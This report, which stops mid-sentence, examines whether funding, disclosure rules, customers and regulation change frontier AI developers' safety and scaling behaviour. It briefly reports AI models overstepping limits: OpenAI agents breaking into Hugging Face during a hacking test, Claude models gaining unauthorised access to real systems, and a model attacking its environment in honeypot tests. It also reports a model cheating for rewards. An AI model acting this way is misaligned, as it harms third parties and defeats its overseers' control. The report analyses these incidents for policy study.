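# Whether financial incentives and disclosure rules change AI developers' safety and scaling behaviour

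## Who funds AI developers and how money and disclosure could change what they do

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Few companies can fund the necessary computing power from their own sales, so most frontier developers depend on investors, lenders or a rich parent company. Some investors, insurers, legislators and trade authorities hope to use that dependence to make careful development profitable or careless development cost more. Others would start with a disclosure rule, which is a legal duty to publish information or report it to an authority, and let readers act on what they learn.

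Financial incentives and disclosure rules are meant to change two kinds of behaviour. Safety behaviour is what a developer does to reduce harm from its models, such as testing them, adding safeguards, improving security, and delaying or withholding a release. Scaling behaviour is how fast and how far it increases the computing power and capability of its models. More safety work does not necessarily mean slower scaling, since a developer may double its testing budget and its training runs in the same year. An incentive or rule may also change a company's reports or share price without changing either kind of behaviour. A change in what the company does is a real effect, and it is much harder to establish than a change in share price.

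### Where the money comes from

A company can pay for data centres from its earnings, or it can raise equity or debt. Equity is money from investors who receive shares, which give them part of the ownership and of any future profit but no promise of repayment. Debt is money the company must repay with interest whether or not it does well. Bonds and notes are tradable debt.

Google DeepMind is a division of Alphabet, whose shares trade on a stock exchange. According to IBTimes UK's *Investors Dump Alphabet Stock After Profit Miss*, Alphabet's operations brought in $42.3 billion in cash in the third quarter of 2026, $9.1 billion less than the $51.4 billion it spent on capital equipment. It also raised $28.7 billion by selling notes and $12.4 billion by selling new shares, and it ended the quarter with $265.1 billion in cash and marketable securities. Meta, a listed company that earns most of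 its revenue from advertising, also has an AI division. Investors who dislike how either division handles safety can only sell their shares in the whole company.

OpenAI is a private company, so its shares do not trade on an exchange. It sells them in funding rounds, which are negotiated sales to chosen investors. OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (February 2026) announced $110 billion from Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank at a "pre-money" valuation of $730 billion, the value that the parties put on the company before the new money arrived. By the end of March the round had reached $122 billion, which brought the company's value to $852 billion and the new investors' share to about 14%. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI valued at $1 trillion after record $157 billion funding round*, Amazon owes $35 billion of its $50 billion only if OpenAI lists its shares or reaches artificial general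 intelligence, a loosely defined point at which AI matches people across most kinds of work. Investors could use the same kind of clause to make funding depend on a safety test.

By November OpenAI had secured about $11 billion of another funding round of up to $20 billion, at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to Nairametrics' *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (2026), which cites Bloomberg. OpenAI had first sought at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, and it had postponed its stock-market listing.

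Two other developers did list in 2026. In an initial public offering, a company sells shares to the general public for the first time, and those shares then trade on an exchange. SpaceX, which had bought Elon Musk's xAI earlier in the year, raised $75 billion this way in June. KNBA's *SpaceX IPO makes history as largest ever* (2026) lists data centres and AI chips among SpaceX's plans for the money. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, followed in November and raised more than $100 billion. WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) reports that Anthropic sold 956 million shares and its seven founders sold about 23 million of their own. The money from the founders' shares goes to the founders, not the company. Once trading starts, nearly every sale is between investors, and the company receives nothing until it issues new shares.

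Many of the largest investors in AI developers also sell to them. Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Micron and TSMC bought Anthropic shares in a private sale alongside the public one, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026). A chipmaker with a stake in a developer gains from both its shares and its chip sales when the developer scales up, which makes it an unlikely source of pressure to slow down.

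### The cost of capital

The cost of capital is the yearly return that investors and lenders require before they fund a company. For debt the figure is easy to see. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of Anthropic's registration statement, notes that the company's bonds carry a rating of BB+, one notch below investment grade, and that its junior debt (which it repays after other debt) seems to trade at a yield of around 8.5%. Shareholders have no such contract, so analysts estimate what they require and then average the two by their share of the funding. Suppose that shareholders want 13% and supply nine-tenths of the money, while lenders want 8.5% and supply the rest. Leaving taxes aside, the cost of capital is

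0.9 × 13% + 0.1 × 8.5% = 12.55%.

A data centre expected to return 12.3% a year is not worth building if the cost of capital is slightly more than that, but it becomes worth building if the cost of capital falls by 50 basis points (half a percentage point). The cost of capital could therefore affect how much AI developers scale.

When a developer raises money by selling equity, its existing owners give up part of the company. To raise $20 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, OpenAI's existing owners give up about 1.6% of the company. At the March valuation, they would have given up about 2.3% for the same sum.

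### Why a developer may spend too little on safety

An externality is a harm or benefit that falls on people outside a transaction and so is missing from its price. For example, a criminal might use a model to break into the computers of a hospital that had no part in the model's sale. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* points to the resulting tension in AI developers' pitch to investors, which is that the companies' value depends on spreading a technology they say could do worldwide harm.

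In a hypothetical example, a developer could spend $50 million on extra testing before a release, which would cut the chance of a serious incident from 2% to 1%. An incident would do $10 billion of damage, so the testing would prevent an expected $100 million of harm, twice its cost. But only $2 billion of the damage would fall on the developer, through compensation and lost business. Its customers would bear $3 billion and strangers $5 billion. The testing would therefore save the developer an expected $20 million (1% of $2 billion), less than the $50 million it costs.

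Customers could in principle make up the difference. Their expected loss falls by $30 million with the tested model, so they should be willing to pay up to that much more for it, which would let the developer break even. But customers mostly can't tell a tested model from an untested one, because a developer that skipped the tests can still describe itself as careful. Economists call this information asymmetry, meaning that the seller knows something about the product that the buyer doesn't.

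Suppose that testing also delays the release, and that a rival earns $30 million of the developer's profit in the meantime. For society, this is largely a transfer between companies, though some of the risk moves with the customers if the rival's model is untested. But the developer's net loss from testing grows from $30 million to $60 million. For this reason, analysts and experts cited by Wang and Soni (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing*, doubt that any leading laboratory would slow down by itself. thezvi similarly reads Anthropic's filing as a commitment to pace development only if the rest of the industry does too.

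Safety spending can benefit rivals in another way. Anthropic told investors that a serious incident at any frontier developer could lead to a public backlash and sweeping regulation for all of them, as reported in Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. If so, each developer's safety spending also reduces this risk for its competitors, who pay nothing for it.

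The argument shows only that developers' profits give them too little reason to attend to safety, not that they neglect it. Founders and staff may care for other reasons, and a damaged reputation may cost developers more than the example assumes. Anthropic told investors that it expects safe and reliable systems to be profitable ("the market will reward it", as quoted by Wang and Soni). It also told them that the returns on its safety spending are unclear, and that safety competes with computing power and salaries for limited funds.

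### Five channels of influence

Someone who wants to close the $60 million gap can use the price of capital, control rights, access to customers and markets, legal penalties, or published information. Each depends on a chain of people, any of whom may fail to do their part.

For the cost of capital to change a developer's conduct, investors and lenders must notice that it takes greater risks than others, and then demand a higher return or refuse to fund it. Enough of them must do so that the developer cannot get the money elsewhere on the old terms. The developer must also need new money and know which conduct made that money more expensive. An extra 30 basis points on a $20 billion loan would cost $60 million over one year. Some investors screen companies by environmental, social and governance (ESG) criteria, which could come to include AI safety. Others may divest, meaning that they sell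 a company's securities or refuse to buy them because of its conduct. Because someone else buys the securities that are sold, divestment affects the developer only if it worsens the terms on which the company later issues shares or borrows, or if it embarrasses the managers. A developer with large cash reserves can wait before raising more money. According to figures quoted by thezvi, Anthropic held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June 2026, before its listing. thezvi also notes that a company's stock and bonds would perform identically if AI killed everyone, so no investor gains by pricing in that outcome.

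Shareholders can use their control rights even when a company doesn't need new money. A shareholder that objects to a company's conduct can try to change it through engagement, which means using votes, resolutions and private talks. It must win over enough other shareholders, or worry the board enough, that the board instructs managers to act differently. The managers must then carry out the instruction at the owners' expense. This requires that shareholders' votes can affect the outcome, but founders sometimes hold a majority. Musk kept more than 80% of the voting power in SpaceX, according to TPR's *SpaceX blasts off with a record-breaking $75 billion IPO* (2026), and Anthropic's founders hold a majority of ordinary votes through a special share.

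Customers and trade authorities have leverage over developers because they control sales. To use it to promote safety, a hospital chain, defence ministry or customs authority would need a safety signal it trusts, such as a certificate or an independent test result, and would have to turn away developers that lack one. The sales at stake must be worth more to the developer than the safety measure costs. If a rival without the certificate sells a better model at the same price, the buyer must also be willing to accept the worse, certified model.

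For a legal penalty to influence a developer's decision about testing, a regulator or an injured person has to discover a breach or a harm, trace it to the developer and prove it, and a court or agency has to impose a sum large enough to hurt the developer. The developer also has to expect all this when it decides. The penalty's effect on the decision depends on its size multiplied by its probability. If one breach in ten leads to a fine, the fine must exceed $600 million to outweigh a $60 million saving.

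Disclosure works mostly by triggering the other channels. The developer has to report something true and specific, and a journalist, researcher, lender or customer has to read it, understand it, and then withhold money, votes or orders, or go to court. Disclosure can also work more directly, when managers improve their conduct because they know they will have to describe it. Strauss and O'Reilly (2025), in *AI Isn’t a Superintelligence. It's a Market in Need of Disclosure*, put much faith in disclosure to investors. They argue that it turns a company's private knowledge into facts that others can verify, and that auditors, banks, reporters and courts all build on it. They objected that OpenAI and Anthropic could raise vast sums privately without such filings. Since the listings of 2026, Anthropic and xAI's parent have had to file quarterly and annual reports, but OpenAI still does not.

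Strauss and O'Reilly would tie disclosure to materiality, the test of whether an investor would care about a fact because it bears on the company's operations, customers or earnings. Courts already know this standard, but it leaves out the externality, because the $5 billion of damage to strangers in the example is immaterial to shareholders as long as nobody can make the company pay for it.

### Governing AI through markets

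*AI Governance through Markets* (Tomei, Jain and Franklin, 2025) is the fullest attempt to combine several of these channels into one scheme. It proposes four mechanisms. Insurers would charge careless developers and users of AI more, or refuse to cover them. Independent auditors would check developers' claims. Large buyers, especially governments, would write safety requirements into their procurement rules. Investors would examine how a company handles AI risk as part of their due diligence before investing.

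All four need comparable facts, so the scheme depends on standard disclosures. Tomei and colleagues suggest, among other things, that developers report each quarter what they spend on computing for each stage of training and for safety work, and publish the scale, frequency and results of their adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. They want a standard format because inconsistent metrics in ESG reporting let companies comply only superficially. They hope to prevent similar "safety-washing" in AI, where developers present their conduct as safer than it is to win customers, investors or goodwill.

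They model the investor's side with a formula for the risk-adjusted value of an investment:

RAV = E(X) − λ · σ(X)

Here E(X) is the expected return, σ(X) the standard deviation of the return (how widely it may vary), and λ the investor's aversion to risk. Take an AI project with an expected return of $100 million, a standard deviation of $80 million and λ = 0.5. Its risk-adjusted value is $60 million. Poor information then distorts λ:

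λ(I) = λ₀ · e^(s·I)

where I measures the information asymmetry, λ₀ is the investor's aversion when there is none, and s says which way ignorance pushes. Tomei and colleagues plot s at +0.5 and −0.5. With I = 1, the first value makes the investor too timid and the project looks worth about $34 million. The second makes the investor too bold, and it looks worth about $76 million.

Better disclosure could therefore draw money into AI as easily as drive it out. That fits the aims of Tomei and colleagues, who want to reduce risk and speed adoption together, but it matters to anyone who hopes to slow scaling. The formula also covers less than the word "risk" suggests. As they acknowledge, E(X) is a private return and leaves out externalities unless someone adds them.

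The proposal is best taken as a hypothesis that, once standard disclosures exist, developers that reduce risk will get cheaper capital, better insurance terms and more contracts, and rivals will copy them. Tomei and colleagues illustrate each mechanism with a single case from another field, such as NASA's purchasing for the Apollo programme, and a single success cannot show how often a mechanism works. They do not claim that markets alone can protect society, and the testing example shows a limit of insurance. A fair premium for the developer's own $2 billion of exposure is $40 million without the tests and $20 million with them. The $20 million discount equals what the tests were already worth to the developer without insurance. An insurer can draw a developer's attention to a liability it had been ignoring, but the other $8 billion affects the premium only if the law first makes the developer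 liable for it.

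## Choosing the behaviour to change and testing whether it changed

An investor or legislator who wants developers to be "more responsible" has to say which quantity should change, in which direction and by when. A rule such as "From January, give outside testers 30 days with every new frontier model before its public release" is specific enough for an outsider to notice a breach, whereas "Test more before release" is too vague to judge. The choice of quantity also matters because a developer that earns money by improving a number will look for the cheapest way to improve it, which may have little to do with safety.

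### The share of computing power spent on safety

Computing power is scarce and expensive, so the share that goes to safety work looks like a good sign of a developer's priorities. Anthropic published an estimate of this share in September 2026 in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. According to Soni, in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next AI models*, safety work used about 6% of Anthropic's computing power for AI research in a sample week in July, and 12% of the computing power for research carried out by AI itself. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026), which dates the week to July 13–20, instead describes the 12% as the share of all research computing that AI-driven research used. Because these accounts conflict, the 12% needs checking against Anthropic's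 definition before anyone relies on it.

The 6% is a share of research computing, so it excludes the computing used to serve customers. Anthropic classed work that helped safety and capability equally as capability work, which makes the figure conservative. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* also reports Anthropic's caution that some safety research depends more on human expertise than on computing power. A company that chooses its own sample week can choose one that makes its figure look better.

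Small changes in how a measure is defined can affect it more than real changes in conduct do. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that monitoring its models uses about 20% as much computing power as the activity being monitored. Suppose a hypothetical developer uses 100 units of computing for research, including 6 for safety research. Monitoring 50 of those units would add 10 more. The safety share would then be 16/110, or 14.5%, if monitoring counts as safety work, and 6/110, or 5.5%, if it doesn't.

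The share of research computing spent on safety also doesn't measure scaling. If the developer's research computing doubles from 100 to 200 units while the safety share rises from 6% to 10%, safety work grows from 6 units to 20, but all other research grows from 94 units to 180. Slowing scaling requires a limit on the amount of computing used for that other research.

Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that each company log every computing job with its size, user, model and data, and publish totals by category. In their example of a slowdown, capabilities research falls from 66% of a company's computing to 20%. They concede that a company determined to cheat could defeat their basic method, but argue that extra auditing could limit the error to about 6%. That would be accurate enough to confirm a change as large as the one in their example. A rise in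 the safety share from 6% to 8% would be much harder to verify, because the developer could fake it by relabelling only 2% of its research computing.

### Other measures

| Measure | What it captures | How a developer can improve the figure without becoming safer or slower |
|---|---|---|
| Safety staff | People available for testing, safeguards and security | Relabel other engineers, or move them for a few months |
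| Time from end of training to release | Time available for testing | Declare training finished early, or let the model wait for chips |
| Tests published | What outsiders can learn about risks | Publish many easy tests and leave out the awkward ones |
| Releases withheld | Willingness to give up sales | Announce the withholding of a model it never planned to sell |
| Training compute | Size of one training run | Split the work between several models |
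| Capital spending | Growth of the whole company's equipment | Rent data centres instead of building them |

Staff numbers are easy to collect but hard to interpret. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says the company moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy in the spring. Each team could return to its old work once it met set criteria, and most had done so by early summer, so a head count in May would have differed greatly from one in July. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that in November Anthropic was moving more than 100 technical staff to safety and related work. Dozens had already moved, mainly from teams that train and run its models. Such a transfer can slow scaling as well as add to safety work, whereas hiring the same number of new people for safety would only add to safety work.

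The time before release has a different weakness, because a developer can use a model internally while withholding it from the public. A model that helps to build its successor may speed up scaling even if the developer never sells it. Anthropic is trying out a rule against this. For 14 days after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research meant to make the next one more capable.

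OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports on "honeypot" tests, which tempt a model to attack the surrounding computer systems instead of solving its assigned task. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, attempted an attack in 56% of tests, and the new Astra model never did. Published results like these can be informative, but OpenAI designed the test, trained the model and published the result. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi doubts that anyone could specify a risk report that a determined company would find hard to game. Scores in public safety indices have the same weakness when they rely on documents that companies publish themselves.

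Capital spending and training compute measure scaling, not safety. Capital spending is useful because listed companies report it in audited accounts, but payments for rented computing power need not count towards it. Anthropic, for example, has promised to buy roughly $800 billion of computing power, by thezvi's reading of its prospectus. It is safer to track at least one measure of safety and one of scaling, and to have someone other than the developer record one of them.

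### Three ways to test for an effect

Once there is a measure, a judge has to estimate what it would have been without the instrument. An event study does this for share prices. It compares a share's return on the day of some news with the return that the market's movement would predict:

abnormal return = actual return − (α + β × market return)

Here β is how strongly the share usually moves with the market, and α is its usual return when the market is flat. On November 30, 2026, Anthropic announced that it had delayed training its next model. Its shares rose about 8% in early trading, according to a Reuters report relayed by Parekh (2026) in *AI*. Using invented figures for the rest, if the market had gained 0.5%, α were zero and β were 1.5, the abnormal return would be 8% − (1.5 × 0.5%) = 7.25%.

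The market reaction to the announcement doesn't establish that investors reward caution. Anthropic had listed only eleven days earlier, too recently for anyone to estimate its β. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that MSCI was adding the stock to its indexes that same day, which forced the many funds that copy those indexes to buy it. The blog also notes that Anthropic's prospectus had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in October, so part of the news was old. The announcement also claimed that Claude was helping Anthropic replace outside software, which Mynavi News connects to a fall in several software companies' shares. Even an event study without these problems would show only what investors expect the company to earn, not an effect on safety.

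A difference-in-differences study can measure conduct directly. It compares the change among developers that an instrument covers with the change among those it doesn't. In the following invented example, a group of lenders offers cheaper loans to developers A and B if they allow more outside testing, but not to C and D. The figures are days of outside testing before a release.

| Developer | Offered the loan | Before | After | Change |
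|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | 35 | 45 | +10 |
| B | Yes | 45 | 95 | +50 |
| C | No | 30 | 50 | +20 |
| D | No | 30 | 50 | +20 |

The average for A and B rises from 40 days to 70, and for C and D from 30 to 50. The estimated effect of the loan is

(70 − 40) − (50 − 30) = 10 days.

A before-and-after comparison would have attributed all 30 added days of testing to the loan, although the other group added 20 days without it. The estimate assumes parallel trends, meaning that A and B would also have added 20 days if nobody had offered them the loan. A judge can check whether testing changed by similar amounts in the two groups in earlier years, but can't observe what A and B would have done this time without the offer.

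The third design uses a legal threshold. Suppose that a law applies only to models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP (arithmetic operations). Models just above the threshold should be much like those just below it, so a sudden jump in testing at the threshold probably comes from the law. The comparison is unreliable if developers choose which side they fall on, which they can do by stopping a training run slightly early. A cluster of models just below the threshold would therefore spoil the comparison, although it would be good evidence that the law had changed scaling behaviour. The result would also apply only to models near the threshold, and the largest developers' models may be far above it.

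### Why a handful of developers is too few

The 10-day effect in the example depends on one company. Without B, the estimate becomes 10 − 20 = −10 days, and the loan appears to have reduced testing. One way to judge how much chance could contribute is to recalculate the estimate for each pair of developers the lenders could have picked. Three of the six possible pairs (A and B, B and C, B and D) give an estimate of 10 days or more, so half of the possible choices would have produced a result at least this large even if the loan did nothing. With only four developers, that share can never fall below one in six. With ten developers in each group, there would be 184,756 possible choices, and a result that few of them matched would be some evidence that the loan had an effect.

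Developers also watch each other. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice drew them to Anthropic, and that those companies then take an interest in the practice. If C and D added their 20 days only because they were copying A and B, the loan's true effect on A and B is 30 days, not 10. If C and D had instead cut their testing to overtake slower rivals, the estimate would be too high.

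Every study design has trouble separating the effects of simultaneous shocks. A new law, a serious incident and a stock-market listing in the same month may all push the same developers in the same direction, and more data from that month would not help to separate their effects. Self-reported data are also a problem, because an instrument may change what developers count before it changes what they do. If A and B had always allowed 60 days of testing but reported only part of it, an offer of cheap loans could lead them to report all 60 days, and testing would appear to increase when it had not changed.

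### The pauses of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while taking a hacking test. OpenAI immediately stopped research runs in which its frontier models could execute code or use tools with access to the internet, then reviewed the runs one by one. It also paused reinforcement learning, training that rewards a model for completing tasks, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run stayed on hold. OpenAI announced these measures on August 18 and gave two reasons: the Hugging Face incident, and early evidence that its Astra model, which was not involved in the incident, might have critical hacking abilities. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI's own safety framework required the company to slow work on Astra until it had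 suitable safeguards. OpenAI restarted the large run on August 28 but was still holding back some smaller experiments on September 1.

Anthropic disclosed on July 30 that its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three incidents during testing. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported another case on August 4. Anthropic paused outside hacking tests of its unreleased models. It also paused training for several weeks on the reinforcement-learning environments (sets of training tasks) it considered riskier. Most of this training had resumed by August 31. Anthropic blamed poor operational security and two faults in the models, which explained away evidence that their targets were real and were willing to do harm to complete a narrow task.

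According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Anthropic said in mid-August that its most capable models would not need a pause if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. A researcher who sorts developers into those that paused and those that didn't would struggle to classify Anthropic. It would be better to measure how many hours of computing each developer stopped, by type of work.

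In September, Amodei (2026) promised in *We Must Pace the Frontier* to give outside evaluators ongoing access to Anthropic, similar to an employee's, so that they could check its safety practices and report incidents. He cited the Hugging Face incident and AI's growing ability to build its own successors. He added that pacing "does not mean halting model training". Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said OpenAI would admit evaluators too. Evaluators had started work at Anthropic by November, but thezvi says the labs were withholding some of the promised access, partly to protect intellectual property.

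### What caused them

A difference-in-differences study of the pauses would have no good comparison group, because the Hugging Face incident was public and Amodei urged every frontier developer to act as if it had happened to them. The remaining option is to work out what we would expect to see under each possible cause.

The incidents explain much of the labs' caution. OpenAI first stopped the kind of work that had gone wrong, and Anthropic built software to block escapes from its test environments. *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (Axios, 2026) cites a source who said the Hugging Face attack began a broader shift in the labs' thinking about scaling. But some of the caution came earlier. Anthropic undid three days of training in February after its Mythos Preview model learned to cheat for rewards, and in April it froze changes to its main training environments for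 about a month. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* presents the transfer of 150 engineers as part of the response to the incidents, although Anthropic dates it to the spring. Anyone judging from that article would credit the incidents with a change that came before them. OpenAI's framework would have required it to slow work on Astra even without the attack.

An incident can also act through the other causes, since it may alarm lawyers, legislators, investors and staff at the same time. Neither company cited fear of liability in its August statements, but a company that expects a lawsuit would be unlikely to mention it. Legal advice, insurance correspondence and the dates when lawyers joined the discussions would be more informative.

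It is easier to test whether the developers acted out of fear of new laws. US lawmakers called for new measures after the incidents, and Rep. Lieu's office published an account of OpenAI's tighter controls that also explains a proposed AI Kill Switch Act. In mid-September, President Trump called fears about AI "a hoax" and rejected new rules, Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*. If the threat of federal law had been their main motive, the developers could have relaxed after that, but Anthropic went on to postpone training its next model. This is only weak evidence against the legal explanation, because Congress, the states and the courts could still act.

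Both companies were preparing to list their shares in August, so they may have wanted to reassure investors. But investors could just as well have wanted them to hurry. thezvi thinks Anthropic's prospectus plays down both the danger of AI and the company's willingness to pay for safety, which would be odd if investors were demanding caution. A safety condition in draft loan agreements or notes from meetings with the banks, dated before a pause, would be strong evidence of investor pressure.

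Signs of pressure from staff are clearer. Dan Shipper, who runs the technology company Every, told Axios in August that researchers inside the labs were seriously worried. Many Anthropic employees signed a letter calling for coordinated pacing, and Jacob Coxon resigned from the company in September, accusing AI companies of "gambling with our lives". The resignation came after the August pauses, so it can't have caused them. Dated internal petitions or threats to quit would show whether managers were responding to their staff or already agreed with them.

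Finally, the companies may have wanted good publicity. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public when Amodei called for a slowdown. Tech Trenches adds that Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after the essay, and that outsiders could not check the later delay because they had never seen the original date. Publicity explains the April freeze less well, since the freeze delayed Anthropic's own work and the company was still explaining it at the end of August. thezvi, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, accepts that several of the company's safety decisions were expensive, though he suspects that other considerations sometimes compelled the company to make them.

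On this evidence, the incidents and the companies' own findings about their models are the best-supported causes of the August pauses. Investors and disclosure rules are much less well supported as causes. Evaluators with access to training schedules and computing logs could test these explanations by comparing hundreds of jobs inside one company. If managers were reacting to the incidents, they should have stopped jobs with internet access first, whether or not the public would hear about it. If they wanted publicity, they should have stopped the jobs that were easiest to announce and least valuable to the company. The evaluators would need schedules fixed before the pause, because the developer could otherwise decide afterwards what the original dates had been.

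## Incentives already at work: customers, rivals and computing contracts

A developer offered cheaper loans in return for more testing already answers to customers, competes with rivals and owes money for computing power. A $60 million incentive might persuade a company to test more if its customers also reward testing, but it would be trivial to a company that expects a delay to cost it billions. Anyone designing such an incentive should therefore first estimate how strong the existing ones are and whether they encourage or discourage testing.

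### What clients will pay for

Most companies that use AI pay a developer for access to a model, adapt it to their business, and lose money or reputation when it misbehaves. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, works out how much safety this arrangement produces. One provider sells access to an AI model to several competing client firms, such as travel agencies that use it as a chatbot. They act in a fixed order:

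1. The provider decides how much safety data to collect, meaning examples that train the model not to give bad legal advice, for instance.
2. Each client bargains with the provider over the access fee.
3. Each client decides how much safety data of its own to add.
4. The clients decide how much to produce, and compete for customers.

Everyone maximises profit and foresees how the others will act later. A client's cost per unit of output is

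c = a + b / (k + n^ρ)^β

where k is the client's own safety data and n the provider's. The exponent ρ lies between 0 and 1, because the provider's general data suit each client's business less well. Accidents cost more when b is higher, β sets how fast they become rarer as data accumulate, and a is the cost that remains however much data there is.

In an illustration with invented numbers, five clients have moderately similar services (0.5 on Tsoy's scale from 0 to 1), with β = 1 and ρ = 0.5. The provider collects 625 examples, which help each client as much as √625 = 25 examples of its own. Each client finds it profitable to have the equivalent of 100 such examples, so it adds 75.

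By Tsoy's formulas, the five clients would make the most combined profit if each stopped at about 65. They go further because a client with fewer accidents has lower costs and takes sales from the other four, though that gain cancels out across the industry. The clients are overspending only from their shareholders' point of view, since the level that maximises profits and consumer benefits together is about 104.

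The provider has the opposite problem. Suppose it has five clients who pay by subscription, and an example costs the provider $50 and a client $1,000. If the provider collected 2,500 examples instead of 625, it would spend $93,750 more. Each client could then collect 25 fewer, saving the clients $125,000 in total. But if the two sides have equal bargaining power, the provider recovers only half of that saving through higher fees. It would lose $31,250, so it stays at 625, even though the change would leave the provider and its clients better off by $31,250 overall.

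Tsoy's formulas also give the effect of several policies in this example.

| Policy | Provider's examples | Each client's own examples | Total per client, in client examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 625 | 75 | 100 |
| Clients must reach a total of 80 | 625 | 75 | 100 |
| Clients must reach a total of 150 | 625 | 125 | 150 |
| Provider must collect 2,500 | 2,500 | 50 | 100 |
| Fines make accidents four times as costly | 625 | 175 | 200 |
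| Subsidy halves the provider's data costs | 2,500 | 50 | 100 |
| Subsidy halves the clients' data costs | 156 | 129 | 141 |

The provider's low spending wastes money here but doesn't make anyone less safe, because the clients make up the difference. For the same reason, a standard or subsidy aimed at the provider only changes who collects the data, unless the standard requires more than 10,000 examples. Above that point, clients no longer add any of their own, so a stricter standard would improve safety. Fines and strict standards improve safety but reduce profits, and a very strict standard could lead clients to stop using the AI model or the provider to leave the market.

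According to Tsoy's appendix, moving liability for accidents from clients to the developer does not change safety if the total liability stays the same, because the developer passes its share back to clients through higher fees. Additional liability increases safety spending if data can prevent most of the accidents. Otherwise, it mainly makes the business less profitable, and safety spending may fall as a result.

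### When a weak standard makes products less safe

*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) finds that weak safety standards for clients can backfire. In its simplest case, a general developer raises a product's safety to some level, a specialist client raises it further, and the two share revenue that grows with the final level. Each one's cost is the square of its own improvement.

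With an equal split and revenue equal to the safety level, the developer raises safety to 0.25 and the specialist adds another 0.25. The product ends at 0.5 and each side earns 0.1875. If a regulator requires the specialist's product to reach 0.49, the developer contributes nothing, because it knows the specialist must reach that level anyway. The developer's profit rises to 0.245, while the specialist pays for the whole improvement and earns about 0.005. The product is slightly less safe than without the rule. Laufer and colleagues prove that, in this version of their game, some weak standard has this effect however the two sides divide the revenue, as long as each gets a share.

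A standard for both sides can do much better. If the developer must reach a safety level of 0.5 and the finished product must reach 1, each side earns 0.25, which is a third more than without regulation, and safety doubles. Each side's effort raises the other's revenue, but neither can rely on the other's promise until the law enforces it. Laufer and colleagues suggest this may explain why some companies ask for regulation.

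Tsoy finds no such backfiring and attributes the difference to a simpler cost function and the lack of competition between clients. The two cases also differ in how clients respond to a lazy provider. Tsoy's clients would collect all 100 examples themselves, while the specialist in Laufer and colleagues' example adds 0.25 from any starting point. Without the rule, a lazy developer would therefore be left with a product at only 0.25, and the rule protects it from that loss. A regulator therefore needs to know whether clients can fix what the developer leaves undone. A travel agency can probably train a chatbot to stop giving legal advice, but is much less likely to be able to remove a model's tendency to break into other companies' computers.

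### How much leverage customers have

Neither analysis uses data from real companies, and Tsoy explicitly leaves out catastrophic risks. Tsoy's analysis covers everyday errors that become rarer with more data, and clients care about these only as far as they cost the clients money. In the testing example from the first section, $5 billion of the damage fell on strangers, and no client in Tsoy's market would pay to prevent that part.

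Anthropic's customers seem to have some leverage. Two of them supplied about a fifth of its revenue in the first half of 2026, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Boasts $16B In H1 Sales Despite $80.7B Net Loss*, and about 80% of its sales depended on usage. Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* reports that its two largest customers in 2025 had no long-term contracts. Such customers could quickly cut their spending if they lost confidence in Claude. Governments that buy from Anthropic can also write safety conditions into their contracts.

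But Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* reports that Anthropic told investors it lacks the computing power to meet customer demand. If one customer leaves, another may take its place. Anthropic's revenue grew by 47% in the quarter when it disclosed its models' break-ins. This doesn't prove that customers were indifferent, since sales might have grown even faster without the incidents, but it makes it hard to argue that they punished Anthropic severely.

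### Racing against rivals

Tsoy expects competition between several providers to lower their fees without changing how much they invest in safety. That reasoning leaves out any prize for being first, which is central to the analysis in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013).

Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest value of capability minus safety wins. Its AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures enmity. At e = 1, a team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

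If nobody knows anyone's capability, including their own, the n teams all choose the same safety level and each has a 1/n chance of winning. A team that cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e. But the cut also makes a disaster more likely in the cases where the team would have won anyway, which costs it ε/n. The gain and the cost are equal when

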